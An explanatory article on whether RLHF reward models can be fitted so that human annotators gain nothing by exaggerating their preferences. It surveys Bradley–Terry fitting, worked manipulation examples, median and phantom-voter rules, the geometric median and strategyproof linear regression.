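# Can reward models be fitted so that annotators gain nothing by exaggerating their preferences?

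## How reward models are fitted and how an annotator can exaggerate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly chatbots, on people's judgements of their output. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers show an annotator (some papers say labeler) two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The developers use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives any response a numerical score. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

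Annotators disagree, for instance about how cautious or blunt a chatbot should be, and one reward model has to serve them all. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) therefore treats fitting a reward model as a way of aggregating preferences, much like counting votes. An annotator who cares how the finished chatbot behaves may then do better by exaggerating a preference than by reporting it honestly. Economists and statisticians have met this problem before, when choosing where to put a public facility or fitting a line to data supplied by interested parties. They know some rules under which exaggerating never helps, the most familiar being to take the median of the reports. Whether such rules carry over to reward models depends a good deal on how the model is fitted.

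### From comparisons to a policy

Most work starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, and the difference inside it is the reward gap. The person picks A 50% of the time when the gap is 0, about 73% when it is 1, and about 95% when it is 3. Adding the same constant to every score under a prompt doesn't change any of the probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a score.

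*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the usual way to fit a reward model. For each recorded comparison, the loss is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is small when the model gives the preferred response a much higher score. Developers choose the parameters that minimize the average loss. This is maximum likelihood estimation of what economists call a binary logit model.

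In deployed systems the reward function is a large neural network. Theorists mostly study the linear reward model instead:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers describing the response, called its features, and θ is a list of d weights, called the parameter vector. The features need not be anything a person would name. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that it is common to take them from the second-to-last layer of a language model. Each annotator i has a separate parameter vector θᵢ, so the model represents disagreement between people as differences in their weights. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that results for linear rewards hold exactly if training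 changes only the weights and not the features, and approximately otherwise.

The scores then have to change behaviour. A policy is the trained system's rule for choosing responses, in effect a probability for each possible response to each prompt. Developers look for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty λ times its distance from a reference policy (they measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

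π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ).

The odds of A against B are the reference odds multiplied by exp(gap / λ), so when λ is small, even a small reward gap makes the system choose the higher-reward response almost every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a second method, best-of-N selection, in which the system draws N candidate responses, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Rawat notes that it inherits the same aggregation problem, because a reward gap is still implicit in the loss.

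The fit usually pools all annotators' comparisons and drops the record of who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the fitted scores then rank responses by Borda count, provided that data are unlimited, all pairs come up equally often and the reward function can take any shape. Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each response by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that training on the fitted scores shifts probability towards responses with higher Borda scores. Voting theorists have long known that Borda count gives voters reasons to misreport their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that the same is true for annotators.

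### A worked example

Suppose three annotators each judge the same two responses to a prompt, A and B, many times. The first truly prefers A at a rate of 0.6, and the other two at a rate of 0.3. (Such a rate can express how strong a preference is. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe someone who picks A in 75% of contexts, and accept that this can often be read as a weak preference for A.) If all three answer honestly and equally often, the pooled rate for A is 0.4. With a single pair, the loss is smallest when the fitted probability equals the pooled rate, so A's fitted score minus B's is log(0.4 / 0.6), about −0.41, and B scores higher.

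If the first annotator now answers A every time and the other two change nothing, the pooled rate rises to (1 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.53. The gap becomes about +0.13, and A scores higher. Any reported rate above 0.9 from the first annotator would have reversed the ranking.

| | First annotator honest | First annotator always answers A |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate for A | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Reward gap fitted to the pool | −0.41 | +0.13 |
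| Chance that the policy gives A, λ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Chance that the policy gives A, λ = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Median of three separately fitted gaps | −0.85 | −0.85 |

The two rows on the policy assume a reference policy that gives A and B equally often. The exaggeration changes the chatbot's behaviour modestly when the penalty is heavy, but when the penalty is light it turns a response that almost never appears into the usual one. The effect is even stronger with best-of-N selection, which depends only on the order of the scores. The system switches from B to A whenever both responses are among the candidates and no other candidate outscores them.

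The last row comes from a different procedure, which fits a gap to each annotator separately (about +0.41, −0.85 and −0.85) and takes the median. When the first annotator always answers A, that annotator's gap grows without limit, but the median stays the same because it depends on which side of it each report lies, not on how far away. (A rate of exactly 1 has no finite maximum likelihood estimate, so in practice one has to cap or penalise large weights.) The median resists the first annotator's exaggeration by ignoring the strength of that annotator's dissent, even when the dissent is mild and honest, so −0.85 is not a better estimate of the honest pool's −0.41.

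### Three forms of exaggeration

The first annotator always answered one way despite having only a weak preference. In the linear model, this amounts to multiplying the annotator's true parameter vector by a large number, which keeps its direction but removes the randomness from the answers. This exaggeration is hard to detect because each answer is one the annotator might honestly have given. It is also limited, because someone who would honestly choose A every time cannot exaggerate further on that pair.

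Such behaviour may not always be dishonest. If the 0.6 came from slips of attention by someone who, on reflection, is sure that A is better, answering A every time would remove noise and overstate nothing. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the main theoretical study of the problem, defines dishonesty so as to avoid this difficulty. In its model, a dishonest annotator picks a false parameter vector and answers as a person with that vector would, noise included. Changing individual answers after the fact does not count as dishonesty, because counting it would make manipulation hard to distinguish from correcting one's own errors.

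Reversing an answer is a cruder way to exaggerate, but it can work because a response's score depends on all the comparisons it takes part in. Suppose that three annotators compare four responses, A to D, and all of them put C and D below the other two. Two annotators prefer B to A, and the third prefers A to B. Averaged over its three opponents, B wins 89% of its comparisons and A wins 78%, so a pooled fit ranks B first. If the third annotator falsely reports preferring C and D to B, B's share falls to 67% and A ranks first.

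Some developers also ask annotators how much better one response is than the other. An annotator can then shift the result with a single inflated rating, which previously took a long run of one-sided choices. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies annotators who report a number between 0 and 1 for each pair. It compares them to a user of a rating site who gives 0 or 10 to pull the average towards their true, more moderate opinion. If the three annotators from the worked example give honest ratings of 6, 3 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, the mean is 4. If the first reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.3, while the median remains 3.

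### Strategic, careless and hostile annotators

In all these cases the annotator chooses answers to bring about a particular result. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, call the resulting errors strategic noise, and place it between random error and sabotage, which is explicitly meant to ruin the estimate. They think it is often too pessimistic to assume sabotage. Strategic annotators will tell the truth if it is in their interest, so a well-chosen rule can in principle recover clean data from them. Against saboteurs, researchers usually try to limit the damage. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe that work, researchers assume that someone has corrupted some fraction of the data and look for estimators that still work despite the corruption.

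Carelessness is a separate problem from exaggeration. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models an annotator's effort and truthfulness separately, since a person can work hard and lie, or be honest but barely read the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues study people who answer without holding an opinion. Such answers do not simply cancel out. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from recorded data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

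A filter for inconsistency would not remove exaggeration, though, because an annotator who always answers A never contradicts themselves and would pass. The honest annotator with a rate of 0.6 contradicts themselves often.

### Truthfulness and welfare, defined

A rule for turning reports into a result is strategyproof if no one can do better than report truthfully, whatever the others report. Write uᵢ for how well a result suits annotator i, f for the rule, θᵢ for the annotator's true parameter vector and D for everyone else's data. Strategyproofness requires

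uᵢ(f(θᵢ, D)) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, D)) for every annotator i, every false report θ′ᵢ and every D.

Because annotators' answers are noisy, Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the strategyproofness condition to expected values over the noise. A rule is approximately strategyproof if no annotator can gain more than a stated amount ε, on average, by lying. Auction designers use a related quantity called regret, the most a participant could gain by misreporting. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that when researchers estimate regret by computer, a poor search for the best lie makes a rule look safer than it is. A proved ε avoids this problem because it covers every possible misreport.

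Strategyproofness on its own is cheap. As Chen and colleagues point out, a rule that returns the same answer whatever the data satisfies it. One therefore needs a measure of how good the result is, and the usual choice is social welfare, the average over annotators of how well the policy does by each one's true reward function:

W(π) = (1/k) · (J₁(π) + … + J_k(π)),

where k is the number of annotators and Jᵢ(π) is the expected reward of the policy π by the lights of annotator i. The approximation ratio divides a policy's welfare by the best that any policy could reach if everyone's true preferences were known. In the worked example, a policy that moves from always giving B to always giving A gains the first annotator 0.41 and costs each of the others 0.85, so average welfare falls by 0.43. This sum takes for granted that a unit of reward means the same for everybody. Under the Bradley–Terry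 model the unit comes from the consistency of a person's choices, so someone who cares deeply but answers erratically counts for little. That is a substantial assumption, and comparisons alone cannot test it.

Many of the classical theorems also require people's preferences to be single-peaked. A preference is single-peaked if it has one ideal value and, on either side of it, results further away are worse. This definition doesn't determine how a person ranks a result above the ideal against one below it. If the first annotator's ideal gap is the true one, +0.41, then with any single-peaked preference they prefer +0.13 to −0.41, because both are below the ideal and +0.13 is nearer.

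### What the annotator cares about

Whether a rule is strategyproof depends on the uᵢ in the definition, which papers specify differently. In the regression model of Chen and colleagues, each person supplies one data point and cares only about the fitted value at that point. The counterpart for reward models is an annotator who cares only about the score of one response, or about one gap. *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning*, by Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, showed that under mild assumptions people with such narrow concerns have reason to tell the truth. It also considers people who have a view of the right value at every input, and a distribution that says which inputs matter to them. Each person's dissatisfaction is the average error over that distribution. An annotator of this kind cares about the entire reward function. Park and colleagues similarly assume that annotators who give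 graded feedback want the pooled opinion to be close to their own.

Kleine Buening and colleagues and Wojtowicz and colleagues both assume instead that annotators care about the policy. This seems more realistic, since people use the chatbot and never see its reward model. The assumption also changes the incentives. An annotator who wants the score gap to be right has an ideal of +0.41 and would be unhappy with a gap of 5. But an annotator who cares about the policy, and likes A even slightly better, wants the system to give A as often as possible, so no gap is too large and the preference over gaps no longer peaks at the true value.

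Hao and Duan take a fourth view, in which annotators want influence for its own sake and try to maximise the weight that the system gives their reports over many rounds. Even the median fails in this case, because only the person whose report is the median gets any weight. Everybody tries to be that person, and in equilibrium all the reports converge on a common value that need not be anyone's true opinion.

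## Theorems about choosing one point: medians and facility location

The oldest results on truthful reporting concern a group that has to settle on one number. In the usual example, known as facility location, a town decides where along a straight road to build a library, and every resident wants it as near home as possible. Positions on the road can represent any quantity on a scale. *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* (Feldman and Wilf, 2011) gives the example of students choosing one temperature for a classroom. The quantity could also be a single weight in a linear reward model.

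### Why exaggeration moves the mean but not the median

Suppose five residents live at kilometres 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. The mean of their addresses is 5 and the median is 4.

If the town builds at the mean of the reported addresses, the resident at 7 can claim to live at 17. The reports then add up to 35 instead of 25, so the mean moves from 5 to 7 and the library is built where that resident lives. This always works on an unbounded scale. If the other n − 1 reports average m, a resident who lives at t gets exactly t by reporting nt − (n − 1)m. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, call a rule with this property arbitrarily manipulable.

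If the town builds at the median, the library goes at 4, below the resident at 7. If that resident claims to live at 17, or at 1,000, two reports are still below 4 and two above it, so the library stays at 4. The resident can move it only by reporting something below 4. A claim of 3 moves the median to 3, which is further from home. The same holds in reverse for residents below the median, and the resident at 4 already has the ideal result. Feldman and Wilf call the median a boomerang rule, because a lie that moves the facility puts it further from the liar by exactly the distance it moved.

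With an even number of reports, people often average the middle two, which again lets people gain by exaggerating. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two people at 0 and 1, where the midpoint is 0.5. The first person can move it to 0 by reporting −1. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports removes the problem.

### Moulin's theorem

The median is not the only rule that works. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980), the economist Hervé Moulin found all the others. In the modern statement by Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, a rule that treats n people alike is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences if and only if there are n + 1 fixed values α₀, …, αₙ such that

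f(r₁, …, rₙ) = median(r₁, …, rₙ, α₀, …, αₙ).

Moulin called the fixed values phantom voters. The designer chooses them before seeing any reports, and they count like extra residents whose reports never change. The argument for truthfulness is the same as before, since a person whose preferred value is above the result still can't raise it by reporting a higher value.

Different choices of phantoms give a wide range of rules. If all n + 1 are at one value, the outcome is that value whatever people report. If the rule must also be efficient (no other value would be better for someone and worse for no one), n − 1 phantoms are enough. Placing half of these phantoms at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median when n is odd, and placing all of them at the bottom gives the lowest report.

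A designer who wants a result closer to the mean can space the phantoms evenly. On a road 12 kilometres long, six phantoms at 0, 2.4, 4.8, 7.2, 9.6 and 12 put the library at 4.8, which is nearer the mean of 5 than the ordinary median is. Jennings and colleagues show that evenly spaced phantoms give the best expected result of any strategyproof rule when results are judged by squared distance and people's ideals are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. But the rule depends on the ends of the scale. If the same five people lived on a road 20 kilometres long, the phantoms would be 4 kilometres apart and the library would go to 7.

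These rules can also be described as a series of votes, one for each value y. Everyone who reports y or more counts as supporting y, and the outcome is the highest y with enough support. The ordinary median requires support from half of the people at every y, while evenly spaced phantoms require a share that rises steadily from none at the bottom of the scale to all at the top. Versions in which some people count for more than others are called generalised median schemes.

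Moulin's theorem requires single-peaked preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that without some such restriction, when there are at least three possible outcomes, the only strategyproof rules that can produce all of them are dictatorships. With single-peaked preferences, people can still rank outcomes on opposite sides of their ideal in any way.

This freedom also explains why no other rules are strategyproof. Suppose a person whose ideal is below the result could lie and move the result below that ideal. Jennings and colleagues point out that there is then always a single-peaked preference with the same ideal for which the new result is better, so the rule is not strategyproof. If everyone cares only about distance, a few odd rules are also strategyproof. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, describe one that returns −1 if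 nobody's ideal is above 0 and +1 otherwise. They also show that no such rules remain if a rule must return the common ideal whenever everyone agrees.

### The cost in accuracy

The median minimises the sum of distances to the reports. Statisticians more often use squared distances, and the mean minimises the sum of those. Feldman and Wilf proved that the median's sum of squared distances is never more than twice the mean's.

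Placing the facility at any point q gives a total squared error equal to the minimum plus n(q − mean)². The minimum is n times the variance, and the mean and median of a list never differ by more than one standard deviation, so the median's squared error is at most 2 times the minimum. For the five residents, the mean gives a squared error of 66 and the median 71, a ratio of 1.08. The ratio reaches 2 when half of the people are at 0 and half at 2, because the median is then at one end and the mean is in the middle.

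No deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee. With two people at 0 and 2, a rule with a ratio below 2 must choose some point p strictly between them. If the second person really lives at p, the rule must choose a point strictly between 0 and p to keep the ratio below 2, but this person can get exactly p by claiming to live at 2. Feldman and Wilf extend the argument to larger groups by moving people one at a time.

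Randomisation improves the guarantee to 3/2. The simplest lottery, random dictatorship, picks a resident uniformly at random and builds at that address. It is truthful, but its expected squared error is exactly twice the minimum for every set of addresses. Feldman and Wilf's rule builds at the mean with probability 1/2 and otherwise runs random dictatorship. Since building at the mean achieves the minimum, the rule's expected squared error is 3/2 times the minimum.

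This lottery is truthful even though it uses the mean half the time. If a person shifts their report by δ, the mean moves by δ/n. The lottery uses the mean with probability 1/2, so their expected gain is at most δ/(2n). With probability 1/(2n) the lottery draws their own report, which puts the library δ away from their home instead of at it. Their expected loss is therefore exactly δ/(2n), at least as large as the gain.

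| Rule | Expected squared error, honest reports | Expected distance for the resident at 7 if honest | Same resident, claiming 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Median | 71 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Random dictatorship | 132 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Mean or random dictatorship, by coin toss | 99 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Under the coin toss, the resident at 7 does exactly as well by falsely claiming 17 as by telling the truth. The rule meets the definition of strategyproofness, but it would not deter someone who had even a small additional reason to exaggerate.

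Feldman and Wilf also proved that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee less than 3/2 times the minimum sum of squared distances. They move two equal groups along the line until they find an arrangement, with the groups four units apart, in which a strategyproof rule must place the facility away from the middle too often to do better. This bound concerns the worst case. The coin toss gives an expected sum 1.5 times the minimum on every set of reports, while the median gives a smaller one unless the mean and median are more than about 0.7 standard deviations apart, so the median is more accurate for data without strong skew.

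The lottery also depends on how people feel about risk. Feldman and Wilf assume that each person minimises expected distance. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, show that if people minimise expected squared distance instead, no truthful lottery improves on 2. The resident at 7 would then prefer to claim about 8.7, which lowers their expected squared distance from 10.6 to 10.3. A small exaggeration now pays because the mean was already 2 kilometres away, and squaring makes a small reduction in a large distance worth more than a small increase from zero. (Choosing one number is the simplest case of their subject, regression, in which the fitted value varies with known features.)

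### Several dimensions at once

A linear reward model has many weights, so the one-dimensional results would need to extend to vectors. The obvious extension is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. It is strategyproof if each person's preferences are single-peaked on every coordinate and separable, meaning that which value they prefer on one coordinate never depends on the values of the others. Each coordinate can then be treated as a separate one-dimensional problem.

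Border and Jordan proved a converse. If a rule is strategyproof for all separable preferences of this kind, and returns the common ideal when everyone agrees, it must apply a separate one-dimensional rule to each coordinate. A designer who wants truthfulness therefore can't let a person's report on one coordinate affect the result on another.

To see why separability matters, suppose a chatbot can be cautious in two ways, by hedging its answers and by refusing requests. We measure both from one annotator's ideal, which is therefore (0, 0). This annotator's dissatisfaction is h² + s² + hs, where h is excess hedging and s is excess refusal. The hs term means that an excess of one makes an excess of the other worse. Two other annotators report (−3, 2) and (3, 2). If the first annotator is honest, the coordinate-wise median is (0, 2) and their dissatisfaction is 4. They can't change the median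 for refusals, but they can compensate by asking for less hedging than they want. Reporting −1 instead of 0 for hedging changes the median to (−1, 2) and reduces their dissatisfaction to 3.

Asking annotators about such interactions and adjusting the result for them would not help. Border and Jordan consider preferences in which dissatisfaction is a quadratic function of the distance from the ideal, and allow cross terms like hs with arbitrarily small coefficients. The only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are then dictatorships. They explain this with an example in which two people each control one coordinate. If the rule adjusts the first person's coordinate to allow for the second person's choice, the second person gains influence over both coordinates and can exploit it.

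This result concerns only exact strategyproofness. If the cross term in the example is 2c·hs instead of hs, the best lie reduces the annotator's dissatisfaction from 4 to 4 − 4c². With c = 0.05, the gain is 0.01. So even weak interactions rule out a perfect guarantee, but in a case like this one the annotator gains little by lying.

If people care only about straight-line distance, their preferences are separable along any set of perpendicular axes, and the coordinate-wise median is truthful whichever set is used, although different sets generally give different results. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, found that a well-chosen rotation of the axes can raise welfare. Their *Monotonic norms and orthogonal issues in multidimensional voting* shows that for other ways of measuring distance, the rule is truthful only with axes that suit the measure.

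The factor of 2 for squared error carries over to any number of dimensions, because the squared error of a vector is the sum of the squared errors of its coordinates. The guarantee for unsquared distances is weaker in more than one dimension. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, showed that in the plane, with an odd number n of people, the coordinate-wise median gives a total distance at most √2 · √(n² + 1) / (n + 1) times the minimum. This ratio is about 1.12 for three people and approaches 1.41 for large groups, and no other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats people alike guarantees a lower one. In m dimensions the known upper bound is √m, which would be 64 for a reward model with 4,096 features, though the true worst case may be smaller.

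The coordinate-wise median can also be a point that is not a weighted average of the reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of three people who report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate has two zeros and a one, so the median is (0, 0, 0). If the three vectors were budget shares, this result would leave the whole budget unspent. If people care about straight-line distance, all three would prefer (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is 0.82 from each report, to (0, 0, 0), which is 1 away.

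*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) notes that taking a generalised median in each coordinate does not work when the coordinates must sum to one. Rescaling the medians to meet this constraint would make every coordinate depend on the reports about all the others, which Border and Jordan's theorem rules out.

### The geometric median

The geometric median avoids that problem. It is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reports. It never leaves the region they span, and it does not depend on the choice of axes. In the example above it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare it to a tug-of-war in which everyone pulls the result towards their own report with the same force, however far away they are. If a person moves their report straight outwards from the geometric median, their pull does not change, so this kind of exaggeration has no effect.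 A colluding minority can't move the result arbitrarily far.

A person can still gain by changing the direction of their pull. El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with three people, whose equal pulls cancel only if they point 120 degrees apart. If the second person is so far to the right that they always pull rightwards, the first person's pull must point in one fixed direction, which confines the geometric median to a line through the first person's report. The third person's report determines where on that line the median falls. If they are honest, the direction from the median to their ideal makes a 60-degree angle with the line, but at the point on the line closest to their ideal, that angle would be 90 degrees. They can move the median to that closest point by reporting a different ideal, whereas an honest report leaves it about 1.15 times as far away.

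El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that this ratio has no upper limit. For any factor, some arrangement of reports lets a person get that many times closer to their ideal. Very large ratios arise when the other reports lie almost along a single line, and the manipulator's ideal has to be in a very particular place. The ratio can also overstate the problem, because one person among many can move the geometric median only a short way. The distance they gain can't exceed the width of the region within which they can move the median, and that region shrinks as the group grows.

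For large groups they prove a more reassuring theorem. Suppose the other people's vectors come independently from one smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average distance, taken at the geometric median, which measures how firmly the group resists a pull in each direction. With enough people, the ratio is very likely to be at most about 1 + SKEW(H), where

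SKEW(H) = max over x ≠ 0 of (‖x‖ · ‖Hx‖) / (xᵀHx) − 1.

SKEW(H) is zero when the group resists equally in every direction, and manipulators can then gain almost nothing. Otherwise, SKEW(H) depends on Λ, the largest eigenvalue of H divided by the smallest. The bound on the ratio is at least (1 + Λ) / (2√Λ) and at most Λ, so it lies between 1.25 and 4 if Λ is 4, and between about 5 and 100 if Λ is 100. In a simulation with 500,000 vectors from a two-dimensional normal distribution, the researchers gave manipulators 1% of the voting power and searched for their best lie. The manipulators gained more as the distribution became more elongated.

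Resistance to manipulation is weakest along the dimensions on which people disagree most, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues call polarised. These may also be the dimensions people care about most. In one two-dimensional example, one dimension is X times as polarised as the other and matters Y times as much to the manipulator. SKEW grows in proportion to XY and is about 49 when X and Y are both 10. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also suspect that one person's lie encourages the next, because the best lie moves a report closer to the polarised line, which flattens the set of reports and gives the next person a stronger reason to lie.

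Their remedy is to reweight the dimensions. They stretch or squeeze the space, take the geometric median there and transform the result back. This weakens everyone's pull along the polarised dimensions. If the new weights balance the group's resistance against what a person cares about, that person's incentive to lie approaches zero as the number of people grows. But people with different priorities may need different weights. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether suitable weights always exist and how to compute them.

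### What a reward parameter vector would have to satisfy

The annotators' parameter vectors are points in a d-dimensional space, so a developer could take their coordinate-wise median. The theorems would guarantee truthfulness only if each annotator's preferences over the result peaked at their own vector θᵢ. As with a single reward gap, this holds for an annotator who wants the scores themselves to be right, but not for one who cares only about the policy's expected reward. It also holds for an annotator who cares about expected reward but gives departures from the reference policy the same penalty λ as the developers do, because the policy trained on θᵢ is then by construction their favourite.

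Even in that convenient case, preferences would also have to be separable. A second-order expansion around θᵢ gives the annotator's loss from a nearby vector θ as roughly

(1 / 2λ) · (θ − θᵢ)ᵀ C (θ − θᵢ),

where C is the covariance matrix of the features under the annotator's favourite policy. This is one of Border and Jordan's quadratic preferences, and the cross terms vanish only if the features are uncorrelated. Features taken from inside a language model have no particular reason to be. A developer could rotate the axes to remove the correlations for one annotator, but C depends on the policy and so differs from one annotator to the next.

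The weights would also have to be free to vary independently. They can still do so when each weight is capped, but not when every vector must have length one. This is a problem because rescaling everyone's vector to the same length is the natural way to stop annotators from gaining influence by answering more consistently than they feel.

Finally, the theorems assume that people report their ideal point, whereas a developer has to estimate it from a limited number of noisy comparisons. The estimate from an honest annotator's answers will miss θᵢ by some amount, so different answers might serve them better. However, Jennings and colleagues show that when one person changes their report, the result of a strategyproof rule on a line moves no further than the report did. So if an annotator cares about how far each weight is from their ideal, lying can gain them at most the error in the honest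 estimate of that weight, and this error shrinks as they answer more comparisons.

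## Theorems about truthful linear regression and its accuracy cost

Fitting a linear reward model to scores is a regression problem. In most work on truthful regression, each person i has one private number yᵢ and a list of public features xᵢ. The designer asks for the numbers and returns d coefficients β (including any intercept), which give each person a fitted value β · xᵢ. Person i cares only about their own fitted value, and their preference over it is single-peaked at yᵢ.

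For a reward model, xᵢ would be the features of a response and yᵢ the score annotator i thinks it deserves. If annotators instead rate how much better one response is than another, xᵢ would be the difference between the two responses' features.

Dekel and colleagues motivate the model with search companies, which pay people to score web pages for given queries. For the query "Jaguar", an animal lover may give the car maker's site an unfairly low score, and a car enthusiast may respond with an unfairly high one. This is very close to annotation, but it fits the model imperfectly, because the animal lover lies about one page to promote others.

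### Why least squares invites exaggeration

Suppose five annotators score one response each, and the reward model is a straight line in one feature. The feature takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the honest scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Least squares fits a score of twice the feature, so the fifth annotator's response gets 8 when they want 10. Each extra point they report raises its fitted score by 0.6, so reporting 13.3 gets them the 10 they want. This makes the fit worse for other annotators. For example, the fourth annotator wanted 4, but their response's fitted score rises from 6 to 7.3.

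Statisticians call the 0.6 the leverage of the fifth point, and it depends only on the features. The five leverages are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Leverages always sum to the number of coefficients, which is 2 here. On an unbounded scale, anyone whose point has leverage above zero can move the least-squares fit at that point to their ideal value, just as anyone can move a mean to their ideal.

### Least absolute error with a fixed tie-break

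If the designer instead minimises the sum of absolute errors, the line passes through the first four points and gives the fifth response a score of 5. The fifth annotator would prefer a higher score, but any claim above 5 does not change the line, and a claim below 5 can only lower it.

Dekel and colleagues proved that minimising absolute error is group strategyproof, which means that no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits some members and harms none. The result covers curves as well as lines if the set of allowed functions is convex (the average of two allowed functions is also allowed). When several functions tie for the smallest total error, the method must break the tie by a fixed rule, such as choosing the function with the smallest norm.

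The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some people lie, that this changes the fit from f to g, and that no liar is worse off. We can also assume that each liar reported exactly the value g gives them, since those reports would also have produced g. Moving the fit a small step from f towards g brings the fitted value at each liar's point closer to the report. It also brings it closer to the truth by the same amount, because otherwise g would have made that person worse off. The step therefore changes the total error equally on the true data and on the false data. It can't reduce the error on the true data, which f minimises, so it can't reduce the error on the false data either. Because total error is convex, f must then fit the false data as well as g does. The tie-break would therefore have chosen the same function both times, which contradicts the assumption that the fit changed.

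With squared error, the small step no longer changes both totals equally, because it changes the error more for a more distant report. Dekel and colleagues show that unless the functions are flexible enough to fit all possible reports exactly, there are data for which someone gains by lying under squared error or any other convex loss whose slope grows without limit. They note that the theorem does not cover ln(1 + eᵃ), whose slope never exceeds 1. The Bradley–Terry loss has this form, with the negative of the reward gap in place of a, so the theorem doesn't settle whether annotators can gain by exaggerating under that loss.

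Losses that flatten out for large errors, which statisticians sometimes use to discount outliers, can also reward misreporting. Dekel and colleagues give an example that uses the square root of the error and four people whose true values are 1, 2, 4 and 6. The single number that minimizes the total loss is 2. If the last person pretends to be more moderate and claims 4 instead of 6, the result becomes 4, which is closer to their true value.

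### Weights, regularisers and quantiles

Chen and colleagues showed that the theorem still holds when the designer gives people different weights, as long as the weights depend only on public features. It also holds when the designer adds a convex regulariser, a penalty on the fitted function that discourages extreme coefficients. The penalty is the same for the true data and the false data, so it cancels in the proof. A strictly convex regulariser also rules out ties. When everyone has the same features and the task is to choose one number, suitable regularisers reproduce all of Moulin's phantom-voter rules.

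The extension helps with practical reward models, which developers usually regularise, but it still requires a convex set of functions. Linear rewards with fixed features form such a set. The functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally do not, because the network may not be able to represent the average of two of them.

Quantile regression weights the absolute error by q when the true value is above the fit and by 1 − q when it is below, so q = 0.5 is equivalent to ordinary absolute error. Chen and colleagues state that other quantiles are not strategyproof in regression, although they are when choosing a single number. In their example, with 20 points and q = 0.4, a person with feature value 13.9 and true value 7.4 supposedly gains by claiming 2,000.

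This appears to be a mistake. The total quantile loss of a function f equals

½ Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + (½ − q) Σ f(xᵢ) + (q − ½) Σ yᵢ.

The last term does not depend on f, so it does not affect the fit. The middle term is linear in f and contains no reports, so it counts as a convex regulariser, and the rule is group strategyproof by Chen and colleagues' own theorem. Recalculating their example supports this. The line that minimises the loss passes through the points with feature values 23.0 and 71.2, and it gives this person about 1.6 whether they report 7.4 or 2,000. An inexact numerical fit may have produced the published result. Within this model, a developer who wanted a reward model to lean towards the lower scores could use a low quantile without losing truthfulness.

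### Resistant lines and hyperplanes

Another family of truthful rules uses medians directly. The resistant line method splits the points into left and right groups by feature value, then chooses the line that makes the median residual (reported value minus fitted value) zero in each group. John Tukey's version uses only the outer thirds of the data.

Chen and colleagues give a short proof that such rules are group strategyproof. Two different lines cross at most once, so at least one group lies entirely to one side of the crossing. Suppose a coalition's lie raises the line throughout that group. For the group's median residual to be zero again, someone whose true value was on or below the old line must have reported a higher value. The new line is further above that person's true value, so they are worse off. The argument does not depend on the median, so a designer could use the third-smallest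 residual in each group instead.

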